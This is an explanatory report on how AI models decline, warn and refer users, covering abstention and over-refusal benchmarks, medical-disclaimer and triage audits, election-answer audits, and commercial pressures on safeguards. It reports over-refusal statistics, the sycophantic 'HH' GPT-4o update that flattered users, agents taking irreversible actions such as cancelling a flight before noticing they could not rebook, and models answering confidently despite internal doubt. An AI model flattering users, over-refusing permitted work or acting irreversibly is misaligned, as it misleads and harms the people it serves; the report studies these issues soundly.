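Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and declined if the answers disagreed. Errors fell, but so did accuracy, which would discourage a developer competing on accuracy from adopting the safeguard. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can limit its guessing to questions with no penalty.

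Models do not yet follow such instructions reliably. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested small open models that had been told to decline a question if their probability of being right was below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate of declining from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed the rate. The four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' study did decline more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they all still scored worse than they would have by declining every question.

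A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model, by estimating the chance that an answer is right and withholding the answer if the estimate is too low. Moon found that this gave better control as long as the estimates were tuned on the same kind of question they were tested on. When they were tuned on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, the method did worse at the 75% threshold than the simple "I abstain" line. A developer who tunes a threshold on questions about common painkillers would have to check it again for antidepressants.

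### How well models decline

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of abstention, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. A question may have no known answer, rest on a false premise, ask about events after the model's training, depend on opinion or leave out essential information. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.

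Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and 2025. Larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones. On a set of medical questions with missing details, models almost never declined. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often than the versions without it, and sometimes gave a definite answer even after their reasoning included doubts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models' internal states indicate whether a problem can be solved, but their answers don't reflect this. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested models on instructions for robots, more reasoning effort again reduced declining in the GPT-5.4 models, and size made little difference.

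Newer models vary too much to generalize about. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight of them 194 multiple-choice questions on Arctic science. Each question appeared in two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one without it, and both versions included the option "I abstain". When the right answer was present, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 36.1% and ChatGPT Astra 63.0%.

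Across both versions, Astra answered about 31% of the time, and 54% of those answers were right. Sol answered about 99% of the time, and 29% of its answers were right. Astra therefore answered roughly 17% of all questions correctly and 14% incorrectly, while Sol answered 29% correctly and 70% incorrectly. Half of the questions had no correct option, so even a perfect model could have answered only 50% correctly. Astra's caution clearly prevented errors, but it depended little on whether a correct option was available. Removing the right answer raised Astra's abstention rate by only 11 percentage points, to 74.1%. No Arctic scientist checked the questions, so some of the designated answers may be wrong.

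These differences between models from one company suggest that how often a model declines depends a good deal on how developers train it. They also mean that the rate of wrong answers is a poor guide on its own. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models to classify invented species of microbe and let them reply "NA". Depending on the model, 0.5% to 92% of replies contained a made-up classification. The small gpt-5-nano did best, slightly ahead of the larger GPT-5, but a program that always replied "NA" would have scored better than both.

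Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* shows the same difficulty in a test of factual knowledge across several fields. Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right, at 68%, while Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on the overall index, which rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for declining. On an earlier version of the list, a model with only about a billion parameters had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. A model that small can store very little factual knowledge, so it probably declined nearly every question.

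An agent also has to decline at the right moment. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks, each with a sound version and a version with a single flaw, such as a missing tool or conflicting instructions. An agent passes a pair only if it completes the sound task and either declines the flawed one or asks for clarification, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. How well models completed sound tasks was largely unrelated to how well they declined flawed ones. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that they couldn't rebook it, then told the user about the problem. Removing a tool from an agent can therefore create a new kind of failure if the agent completes the other steps first.

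### Refusing too much

Tests of over-refusal measure how often an assistant turns down requests it should accept. They mostly concern suspected harm, and their definitions are poorly suited to cases where an assistant refuses because it would do the task badly. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), for example, counts a refusal as justified if a policy, an approval requirement or a hazard calls for it, so an agent that declines a safe request it would handle badly could count as over-refusing. Some harm tests have the opposite bias. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives full marks for refusing to advise on heavily regulated industries and no credit for sound advice. Many models scored below 0.10 on this measure.

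Most over-refusal tests also stop after one reply, whereas a real user can go on to explain the request. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, April 2026) presents a benchmark that continues the conversation. It has 398 requests that sound harmful but have an innocent purpose. For example, a user asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media for a marketing course. A language model played the user, who sometimes explained the purpose and sometimes only complained or repeated the request. Zheng and colleagues scored 14 models against checklists of the harmless information each user needed.

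The first replies covered 10.5% to 37.6% of the checklists, depending on the model. When the user stated the purpose at the start, single replies covered 25.1% to 72.1%, so the models had been leaving out information they could give. When the user explained the purpose later in the conversation, coverage reached 37.0% to 75.2%, and 13 of the 14 models ended above their single-reply figure. Part of that gain may come from having several replies to cover the list, because coverage also rose by about 5 to 20 percentage points when the user explained nothing.

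The extra help also raised the average rating for harmful content, from 1.5 to 2.1 on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 1.5 to 3.9 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Conversations ended at similar levels of harm however cautious the first reply was, even if it was a firm refusal. A brief question about the user's purpose might achieve as much as a refusal and annoy users less.

After a competence refusal, the useful clarification is a missing fact. Giving the dog's weight turns an unanswerable question into simple arithmetic, while explaining a good purpose won't improve an assistant's knowledge of drug interactions. An assistant that asks for the missing fact answers more questions without losing accuracy, which a threshold alone can't achieve.

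### After the refusal

The simulated users in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark always continue for a fixed number of turns. Real users may leave sooner, and the value of a refusal depends on what they do next, which a benchmark doesn't record. In the example with 1,000 questions, declining the hardest 150 removes 90 wrong answers from the assistant's record. If the people who asked those questions turn to a source that is also right 40% of the time, they still get 90 wrong answers. If they all reach a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time, they get seven or eight. The assistant's coverage and selective accuracy are the same in both cases, so its maker can find out which happened only by following up with the people the assistant turned away.

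## What audits show about warnings and health modes in consumer assistants

Researchers audit assistants by asking them ordinary questions and recording the answers. These audits show which warnings and referrals the public gets, which refusal benchmarks don't measure. Many of them concern medicine, where warnings have changed a great deal since 2022.

### The disappearing medical disclaimer

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions, 100 on each of five topics, to language models released between 2022 and 2025. They drew the questions from common internet searches. They also asked models that accept images to interpret 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images. Every model received every item three times.

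The researchers searched the answers for statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". These appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models.

Those averages make the trend look smoother than it is. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most of the 2024 figure comes from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. If the average weights that year's nine models equally, as the 2023 and 2025 averages do, the other eight averaged about 1.3%. Among the 2025 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers in 2.1% of answers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 1.8%, while GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none.

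Sharma and colleagues report that the rate of disclaimers on medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second figure doesn't fit their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave disclaimers for 68.8% of chest X-rays and about 26% of the other images. A simple average of the four 2025 models would be about 10%. Successive versions of GPT-4o give clearer evidence of a decline, because the company and the images stayed the same. Disclaimers on mammograms fell from 11.7% in the May 2024 version to 1.7% in the August version and none in the November version.

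The topic made a large difference too:

| Topic | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022) | All models, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 80.7% | 12.6% |
| Symptoms and treatment | 27.3% | 14.1% |
| Emergencies | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Test results | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Medicines and interactions | 0.3% | 2.5% |

The old disclaimers were common in answers about mental health but nearly absent from answers about drug interactions, where a mistake can cause bleeding. Someone asking GPT-3.5 Turbo about taking aspirin with escitalopram would almost never have seen one, so that user lost very little when disclaimers disappeared.

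### Referrals in place of disclaimers

Sharma and colleagues deliberately did not count advice to see a doctor, because it is not an explicit statement of the model's limitations. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) did count it, with very different results. The study gave four models 227 real questions that patients had sent to online doctors about undiagnosed symptoms. Of the 908 answers, 97% included advice to consult a professional, at least if symptoms persisted or got worse.

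Both studies tested Grok 3. It gave no disclaimers in the first, but 89% of its answers in the second contained an explicit or urgent referral. The questions differed, and people with undiagnosed symptoms are especially likely to need a doctor. Even so, the two results are compatible, because models have largely stopped saying that they are not doctors but still tell users to see one.

All four models gave stronger advice to seek care when the raters, a doctor and a psychologist, had judged the patient's question more urgent. But the models differed widely in how readily they gave urgent advice. GPT-4o told people to seek care urgently in only 23 answers, two of them about minor complaints, so at least 19 of the 40 most urgent cases got no such advice. For some of those, a prompt appointment may have been enough. Claude Sonnet 4 gave urgent advice 87 times, so at least 47 of those answers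 went to people with less urgent problems. GPT-4o also scored the answers, and its agreement with doctors who scored a sample was only moderate to substantial.

Dropping disclaimers seems mostly to have removed text that did little for safety. A fixed sentence about not being a doctor is easy to ignore because it never changes. A referral that becomes firmer as the danger rises is more useful. The evidence on whether disclaimers change behaviour is mixed. Reis cites one study in which they had minimal effect and another in which people who heard one were significantly more likely to contact a health professional.

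A referral doesn't replace a missing warning about the assistant, though. "See your doctor" is advice about the patient's condition, and a reader can follow it while still believing everything else in the answer, without learning that nobody has tested the assistant on the subject. Referrals can also become so routine that people ignore them. Online advice would have been enough at first for about a third of the patients in Reis's sample, yet three of the four models still gave most of them an explicit referral.

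Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. Adapting them is worthwhile, but putting one on every answer would again teach users to ignore them. It would be better to show a specific statement, such as "this assistant often misses interactions between three or more drugs", and only where tests support it.

Both studies sent single questions through developer interfaces, so they missed the notices that apps display around a conversation, such as ChatGPT's standing reminder to check important information, and anything that changes as a conversation goes on. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* describes a complaint against OpenAI alleging that ChatGPT first told a user to see a physician, then dropped that advice in later conversations and played down the symptoms of a near-fatal blood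 clot in the lung. No court has yet established what happened, but an audit of first replies could not have detected such a change.

### ChatGPT Health as a scoped mode

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 and first offered it to a small group of early users. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space inside ChatGPT where people can connect medical records and fitness apps. Health stores its files, conversations and memories separately. It can use information from a user's ordinary chats, but those chats can't use information from Health. OpenAI doesn't train its main models on Health conversations.

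OpenAI says Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". It suggests using Health to explain lab results, prepare questions for an appointment and interpret fitness tracker data. For testing, OpenAI used HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations scored against criteria written by doctors. More than 260 physicians had also given feedback on model answers, over 600,000 times in all.

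Health is therefore a scoped mode, but its boundary mostly protects privacy. When someone raised a health question in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT would suggest moving to Health for the extra data protection, not for more accurate answers. Ordinary ChatGPT still answered health questions.

### The emergency test

The first independent evaluation appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February, and Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes its design. Doctors wrote 60 cases across 21 specialties, and three physicians decided how urgently each patient needed care. The researchers then varied the circumstances in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or having someone play down the symptoms, which produced 960 answers.

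Health handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well. But according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies and too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting.

According to Pulse Today, OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use Health and that the company keeps updating the model. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) support the first point in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They examined the released data and found that only four of the 60 cases had immediate emergency care as the single correct answer. Two were versions of an asthma attack and two were of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication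 of diabetes. With 16 variations each, the four cases produced 64 answers, of which 33 were not urgent enough. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33, so Health failed on about 88% of the asthma answers and 16% of the diabetes answers. The 52% is the average of the two.

The original prompt also made the model choose one of four letters and forbade clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four cases to six general models, changing the format each time:

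| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with the original instructions | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |

The scorers placed all the failed recommendations in patient-style free text in the "within 24 to 48 hours" category. Many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. A doctor who checked a sample thought the asthma case did not clearly require the emergency department.

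The critique shows that 52% is a poor estimate of how often Health fails people in emergencies. It doesn't show that Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test Health itself, which was unavailable in their region. Conditional advice also works only if the patient can take the measurement and will act on it.

In the original study, the odds of less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high when the case included someone minimising the symptoms, according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). If a patient would otherwise get such advice one time in ten, that increase would make it nearly six times in ten. This result deserves more attention than the headline figure because frightened people and their families often play symptoms down, so the weakness could easily matter in ordinary use.

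The researchers also found that Health's crisis-line alert, which was meant for people at high risk of suicide, appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when a user described a specific plan. A warning that misses the most serious cases can be worse than one shown at random if users or their families take its absence as reassurance.

The released data also allow a rough comparison between Health and general models, in which Health did not judge urgency noticeably better. On the basic versions of all 60 cases, Health chose an acceptable level of urgency 80.0% of the time, while the six general models averaged 81.8% with the same prompt. Sixty answers are too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction, and Health could not benefit from its access to medical records because it was instructed to use only the information in the message.

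OpenAI has since reported large improvements. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), doctors rated answers from the newer GPT-5.5 Instant above answers that other doctors had written with unlimited time and internet access. The company's automated monitors also flagged possible factual problems in 71% fewer health answers than two months earlier, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, the company's head of health products said at a July briefing that its latest models correctly recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time. These results all come from the company's own tests, and the 99% figure depends on how many of the cases are as debatable as the asthma attack.

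### Did the health mode steer anyone?

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, among people with access to Health, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place outside it. People asked about food allergies while planning dinner, for example, and few switched to Health to do so. When OpenAI opened Health to all adult users in the United States on 23 July, it removed the need to switch by letting ChatGPT use connected medical information in any conversation, with the user's permission.

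This is the best available evidence on how people respond to a voluntary scoped mode, and it is discouraging for designs that rely on users to choose the right mode. The maker of such a mode can either send people to it automatically or extend its tests to the places where people already ask. OpenAI's change makes the data available in ordinary conversations, which makes sense if the model's health test results also apply there. The testing then has to cover conversations that change topic, such as a question about restaurants that turns into one about allergies.

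Health offers one safety benefit. A user who asks about aspirin may not think to mention escitalopram, but an assistant that can read the medication list could warn about the interaction without being asked. OpenAI warns that a record may still list a medicine the patient has stopped taking, so the assistant should check the list with the user. By default, Health asks permission before using the records, which protects privacy but doesn't help the user judge the answer. Users can choose "always allow" to stop seeing the prompt.

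The same features could increase overreliance. An answer that cites the user's own blood test may seem more trustworthy than it is, especially in a product that has "Health" in its name and is publicized as having input from hundreds of doctors. No study in this literature measures whether that happens. Weekly users with health questions grew from 230 million in January to more than 300 million in July, but these figures don't show whether people over-rely on Health, because they cover all of ChatGPT during months when few people had access to it. Mount Sinai's announcement said that about 40 million people used Health daily, but Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) attributes that figure to ChatGPT as a whole.

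OpenAI could cheaply run a direct test by giving people the same answers, some of them wrong, under either the Health name or the ordinary one, and recording who followed the bad advice.

### Break reminders and "not human" reminders

Some friction depends on how long people use an assistant, regardless of what they ask. On 4 August 2025, ChatGPT began showing a pop-up during long sessions. It tells users they have been chatting a while, asks whether it is a good time for a break, and offers two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced the feature but did not specify how long a session must last to trigger it or report any measured effect.

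OpenAI said it would keep adjusting the pop-up reminders so that they "feel natural and helpful". That is a risky target, because people's opinions of friction have been a poor guide to whether it works. Users can dismiss the pop-up with one click, and the heaviest users will see it most often, so it will probably lose its effect fastest on the people it is meant for. OpenAI could test this by withholding the pop-up from a random group and comparing how long people continue, how they sleep and how they feel a month later. Shorter sessions alone would be weak evidence that the pop-up works, because some people would come back after ten minutes.

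Some laws now require a related measure: reminding users at intervals that they are talking to a machine. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) argue that repeating this reminder may fail or do harm. People who knowingly turn to a chatbot for company learn nothing new from it, and it may only remind isolated people that no person is there.

The case for the reminder is that a user who knows something at the start of a conversation may not keep it in mind for hours. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. A user who has begun to believe that a chatbot loves them, or a child who was never sure what it was, might benefit from a plain correction. The reminder takes only a moment to read, and honesty is a reason to give it at least once.

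The two sides are partly talking about different users. A clear statement at the start helps people who don't already know the information, and hardly anyone objects to it. The dispute is about repeating it, and the objection seems stronger than the case for repetition, because a message on a timer is the same for a confused user as for a lonely one. A reply that responds to what the person has just said, and helps them reach a friend or a counsellor, is more likely to help both. This is a judgement about likely effects, and confirming it would require an experiment that measures loneliness and distress as well as time spent chatting.

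### Sending voters to the official source

Voting is one of the easiest subjects on which to steer people well, because election offices publish the correct deadlines for free and people can quickly follow a link to them. *Voter's Helper* describes how Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's search service declined election questions during the 2024 presidential election and referred people to other sources. By the 2026 midterms, both companies' assistants were answering these questions.

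The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, which McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) adds that 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones, which is more harmful than giving earlier ones.

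OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Anthropic said some of Claude's election safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic's objection is fair in principle and applies equally to the medical audits. But companies have been making it for some time, and Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports the same explanation after an earlier test. A company that wants outsiders to test the real product could give them a way to do so at scale.

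Anthropic's main safeguard was to have Claude look up current information. Its *Election safeguards update* reports that two models searched the web for 92% and 95% of test questions about the midterms. These figures measure how often the models searched, but a search can still lead to a bad source. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), a *Washington Post* analysis of more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots, found that errors often came from websites that were themselves wrong and appeared to use AI-generated text. Partnerships with suppliers of trusted election data did not prevent these errors.

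States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) looked at whether assistants sent voters to the official source. In early 2026, it found no factual errors in 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google about three states, a much better result than October's, on a narrower set of questions. But ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in only 39.4% of its answers. It did so in 88.2% of answers about polling places, which it couldn't identify without the voter's address, but in only 33.6% of the rest, where it had an answer to give that might be out of date.

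Around 2 February, partway through the study, Google moved closer to refusing election questions by replacing its written summaries with lists of links. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, but recommendations of the official site fell from 55.6% of answers to none, because the lists didn't explain which source to trust. The change removed the assistant's own mistakes, but voters had to choose among the websites themselves.

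An assistant could instead give the deadline with a direct link to the state's page and the date it last checked. Voters would still get the correct answers, which were 86% of October's total, and could check for errors in one click. Neither study recorded whether voters follow such links. Because a wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting, the assistant could also show the official page first and its own summary underneath.

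## Commercial reasons to remove friction and to keep it

If an assistant shows voters the official election page before its own summary, some will leave at that point. The product team would see the drop in use within days but would probably never find out who registered on time because of the link. Companies often choose between designs by comparing usage figures, which can lead them to pick the design with less friction even when nobody wants a less safe product.

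### How product tests select against friction

Companies usually compare two versions of a product with an A/B test, which gives each version to a random group of users and compares how the groups respond. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company measures in such tests of ChatGPT: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. All of these measure how people react to an answer, and people may react well to a wrong answer.

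In the worked example, a targeted warning appeared on 1,000 requests and prevented 8 errors. In an A/B test, all 1,000 users would lose five seconds. The eight who avoided an error would be unlikely to know it, so they would have no reason to rate the product more highly. A one-week test would also miss later benefits, such as preventing a bleed three weeks after the warning.

The planning panels in the Microsoft experiment improved people's briefs but lowered their ratings of the AI, so the panels would probably have failed such a test. A company could instead score the quality of people's work or contact them a month later, but both methods are slower and more expensive than counting clicks.

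OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That is reasonable when users can tell good answers from bad ones, but users who can't may keep returning to an assistant that misleads them.

People may also return because they have become dependent on the assistant. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use causes harm. But it does mean that some of the most frequent users are doing badly.

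### The version called HH

The Times investigation describes a case in which OpenAI gave return visits more weight than staff doubts. In April 2025, the company was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers made many candidate versions, kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety tests, and tried those on some users. A version known internally as HH was the clear winner. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

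OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH by hand and thought it felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. The company released it anyway on 25 April. Users immediately complained about the flattery, and within two days OpenAI had decided to withdraw it.

OpenAI confirms that it launched the update because users liked it, despite the testers' doubts, and says this was "the wrong call". Its account differs from the Times's on how clear the warning was, which matters because vague unease is easier to overrule in good faith than a specific objection. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, though some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

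User approval had also influenced the model's training, since the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its reward signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. None of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

HH changed the assistant's tone and did not remove a warning or a confirmation step, but it is relevant because companies can use the same tests to decide whether to keep friction. The mistake was easy to catch because users could see the flattery. They are much less likely to complain that a referral to a pharmacist has disappeared.

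OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. But it first went back to GG, the March version, because GG had improved at mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly described the last couple of updates, which included GG, as too sycophantic.

### Code Orange

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

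That deadline was less than three months away. Friction that prevents harm the following spring can't help a team meet such a target, but a design that drives away 1% of daily users would erase about a fifth of the planned growth.

Newsday reported that a "code red" followed in December, when Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT and delay other products. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that he asked for "better use of user signals", including one-click feedback. Relying on such feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, according to the Journal, but had also raised daily use considerably. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, according to a passage from the article quoted in a blog post by ziyunli. Users could therefore come to prefer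 a model that was hardly more capable.

OpenAI may well have missed the 5% target. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief based on estimates of app use, found that ChatGPT's mobile app had lost daily users in the United States for four months in a row by February 2026. These figures exclude people who use the website. According to The Information, OpenAI's leaders told investors that growth recovered after two updates that made the model warmer and better at workplace tasks. Since both changes came together, the recovery doesn't show how much warmth contributed.

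The Times reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Their account of HH is well supported because OpenAI has confirmed the main decision. Their account of Code Orange relies on internal messages that employees described to them. The reporting covers only one company, and insiders are more likely to remember a launch that went wrong than one that staff stopped. The reporting also does not show that OpenAI removed any particular safeguard to meet the target. The company was adding safeguards at the time, including break reminders and alerts for parents whose children indicate plans to harm themselves.

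### The backlash over GPT-4o

Users can also put pressure on a company directly. Many protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o at the launch of GPT-5. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 2026) reports that within days Altman promised to keep the old model available to paying customers. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. This time it did not reverse the decision, although thousands of messages about the model filled the live chat during a podcast interview with Altman.

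By then, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If the percentage refers to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in late 2025, the number would be 800,000. Either figure understates how many people liked the model, because only paying customers could still choose it.

The protesters objected partly to the newer models' added guardrails, which were meant to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationship some people had formed with GPT-4o. But the newer models also had a colder tone, and some users had expected a larger gain in ability. OpenAI responded by letting people choose a friendlier style, which suggests that a company can restore some warmth without removing every safeguard.

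### Does removing prompts make programmers more productive?

Anthropic gives a commercial reason for replacing approval prompts with an automated check in Claude Code. It reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use the check ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code).

But these users were not a random sample. Programmers who give an agent long tasks have the most to gain from turning the prompts off, and they may have been shipping more code already. Suppose that busy programmers ship 12 changes a month and others ship 6, whichever mode they use. If two-thirds of the people using the automated check are busy programmers, and one-third of the people who kept the prompts are, the first group averages 10 changes a month and the second averages 8. The first group ships 25% more even though the automated check made no difference.

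Good engineering could also explain both facts. A team with thorough automated tests can ship code quickly and may feel safer leaving an agent unattended. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful work, since people can split the same work into smaller ones.

Interruptions take time, so some real gain is likely. Anthropic could measure it by randomly choosing which companies get the new default first. It would need to count faulty changes and security incidents as well as pull requests.

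### Subscriptions, computing costs and lawsuits

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep friction. Subscribers pay the same monthly fee however long their sessions last, but longer sessions use more computing power. A break reminder can therefore save the company money without losing it a subscriber. OpenAI says its goal "isn't to hold your attention" and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

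Subscriptions still depend on people coming back, since someone who stops using a product will eventually cancel it. The company therefore has less reason to oppose a break than to oppose a refusal that disappoints the user. HH also shows that subscriptions don't remove the pressure to please users, because OpenAI released it well before ChatGPT carried any advertising.

Computing costs have already led OpenAI to limit use. OpenAI says its free and low-cost plans require significant infrastructure, and free users can opt out of advertisements for fewer daily messages. But a message limit is poorly targeted as a safety measure because it applies regardless of a question's risk. It could allow a question about a drug interaction early in the day and block one about a recipe later.

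Business customers have a stronger interest in limits because the person who buys the software is often not the person who uses it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes engineers who hated monitoring approval prompts, but whose employer found it too dangerous, for security and legal reasons, to let them skip permissions altogether. One of them, Kai, had built a prototype that sent sensitive actions to a person for review. Kai now uses the automated check for coding but returns to approving each step when the work affects other teams.

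An employer has to pay if an assistant deletes its database, so it has reason to accept some delay. Anthropic initially left the automated check off by default for Enterprise customers so that their administrators could review it first. Administrators can disable it for a whole company or add actions that it must always block. A member of the public has no administrator to do this, and usually chooses a product without knowing which safeguards it has.

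Lawsuits also give companies a reason to prevent harm. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, and several US states have since sued it too. A single death can cost a company far more in court than it would earn from that user's subscription. Lawyers and investors can make that argument to a product team that looks only at its usage figures.

But legal pressure is uneven. A family may sue over a suicide, but hardly anyone sues over an hour wasted on bad advice, and the cause of a medical error is often hard to prove. The sharp fall in medical disclaimers suggests that fear of lawsuits did not lead companies to keep even a form of friction that is easy to include. A company worried mainly about liability may also choose a warning that helps its defense in court over one that users act on.

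### What advertising changes

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States. Each further answer in a long conversation costs money to produce, but with advertising it may also carry a paid placement. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre, Goutbeek (2026) expects advertising to reward companies for making people emotionally dependent, agreeing with them too readily and collecting intimate information. The paper calls for restrictions on advertising in AI products that people use for emotional support, and for independent safety ratings like those for new cars.

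Before it began showing advertisements, OpenAI committed in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) to not optimising for time spent in ChatGPT, not letting advertisements influence answers, and keeping them away from health, mental health and politics. Someone who asks about aspirin and escitalopram should therefore see no advertisement, and OpenAI loses no advertising income by sending that person to a pharmacist. This removes one reason to keep a risky conversation going, as long as the system recognises that the conversation is about health.

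Advertising still earns OpenAI little per user. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), advertising income reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is less than a dollar a year per user, compared with $96 from a Go subscriber at the US price. But the business is growing quickly, and had reached 89 countries by 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

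Goutbeek's argument is a prediction, and no one has yet shown that advertising has changed ChatGPT's answers or safeguards. The most useful early sign of such an effect would be a change in what OpenAI measures. A company can avoid optimising for time spent and still reward teams for daily visits, which give it more chances to show advertisements.

### Would users leave?

Even a company that wants more friction may fear losing users to rivals if it adds friction alone. If that fear is justified, voluntary measures will stay weak until every company has to add friction. The available data on switching only partly support that fear.

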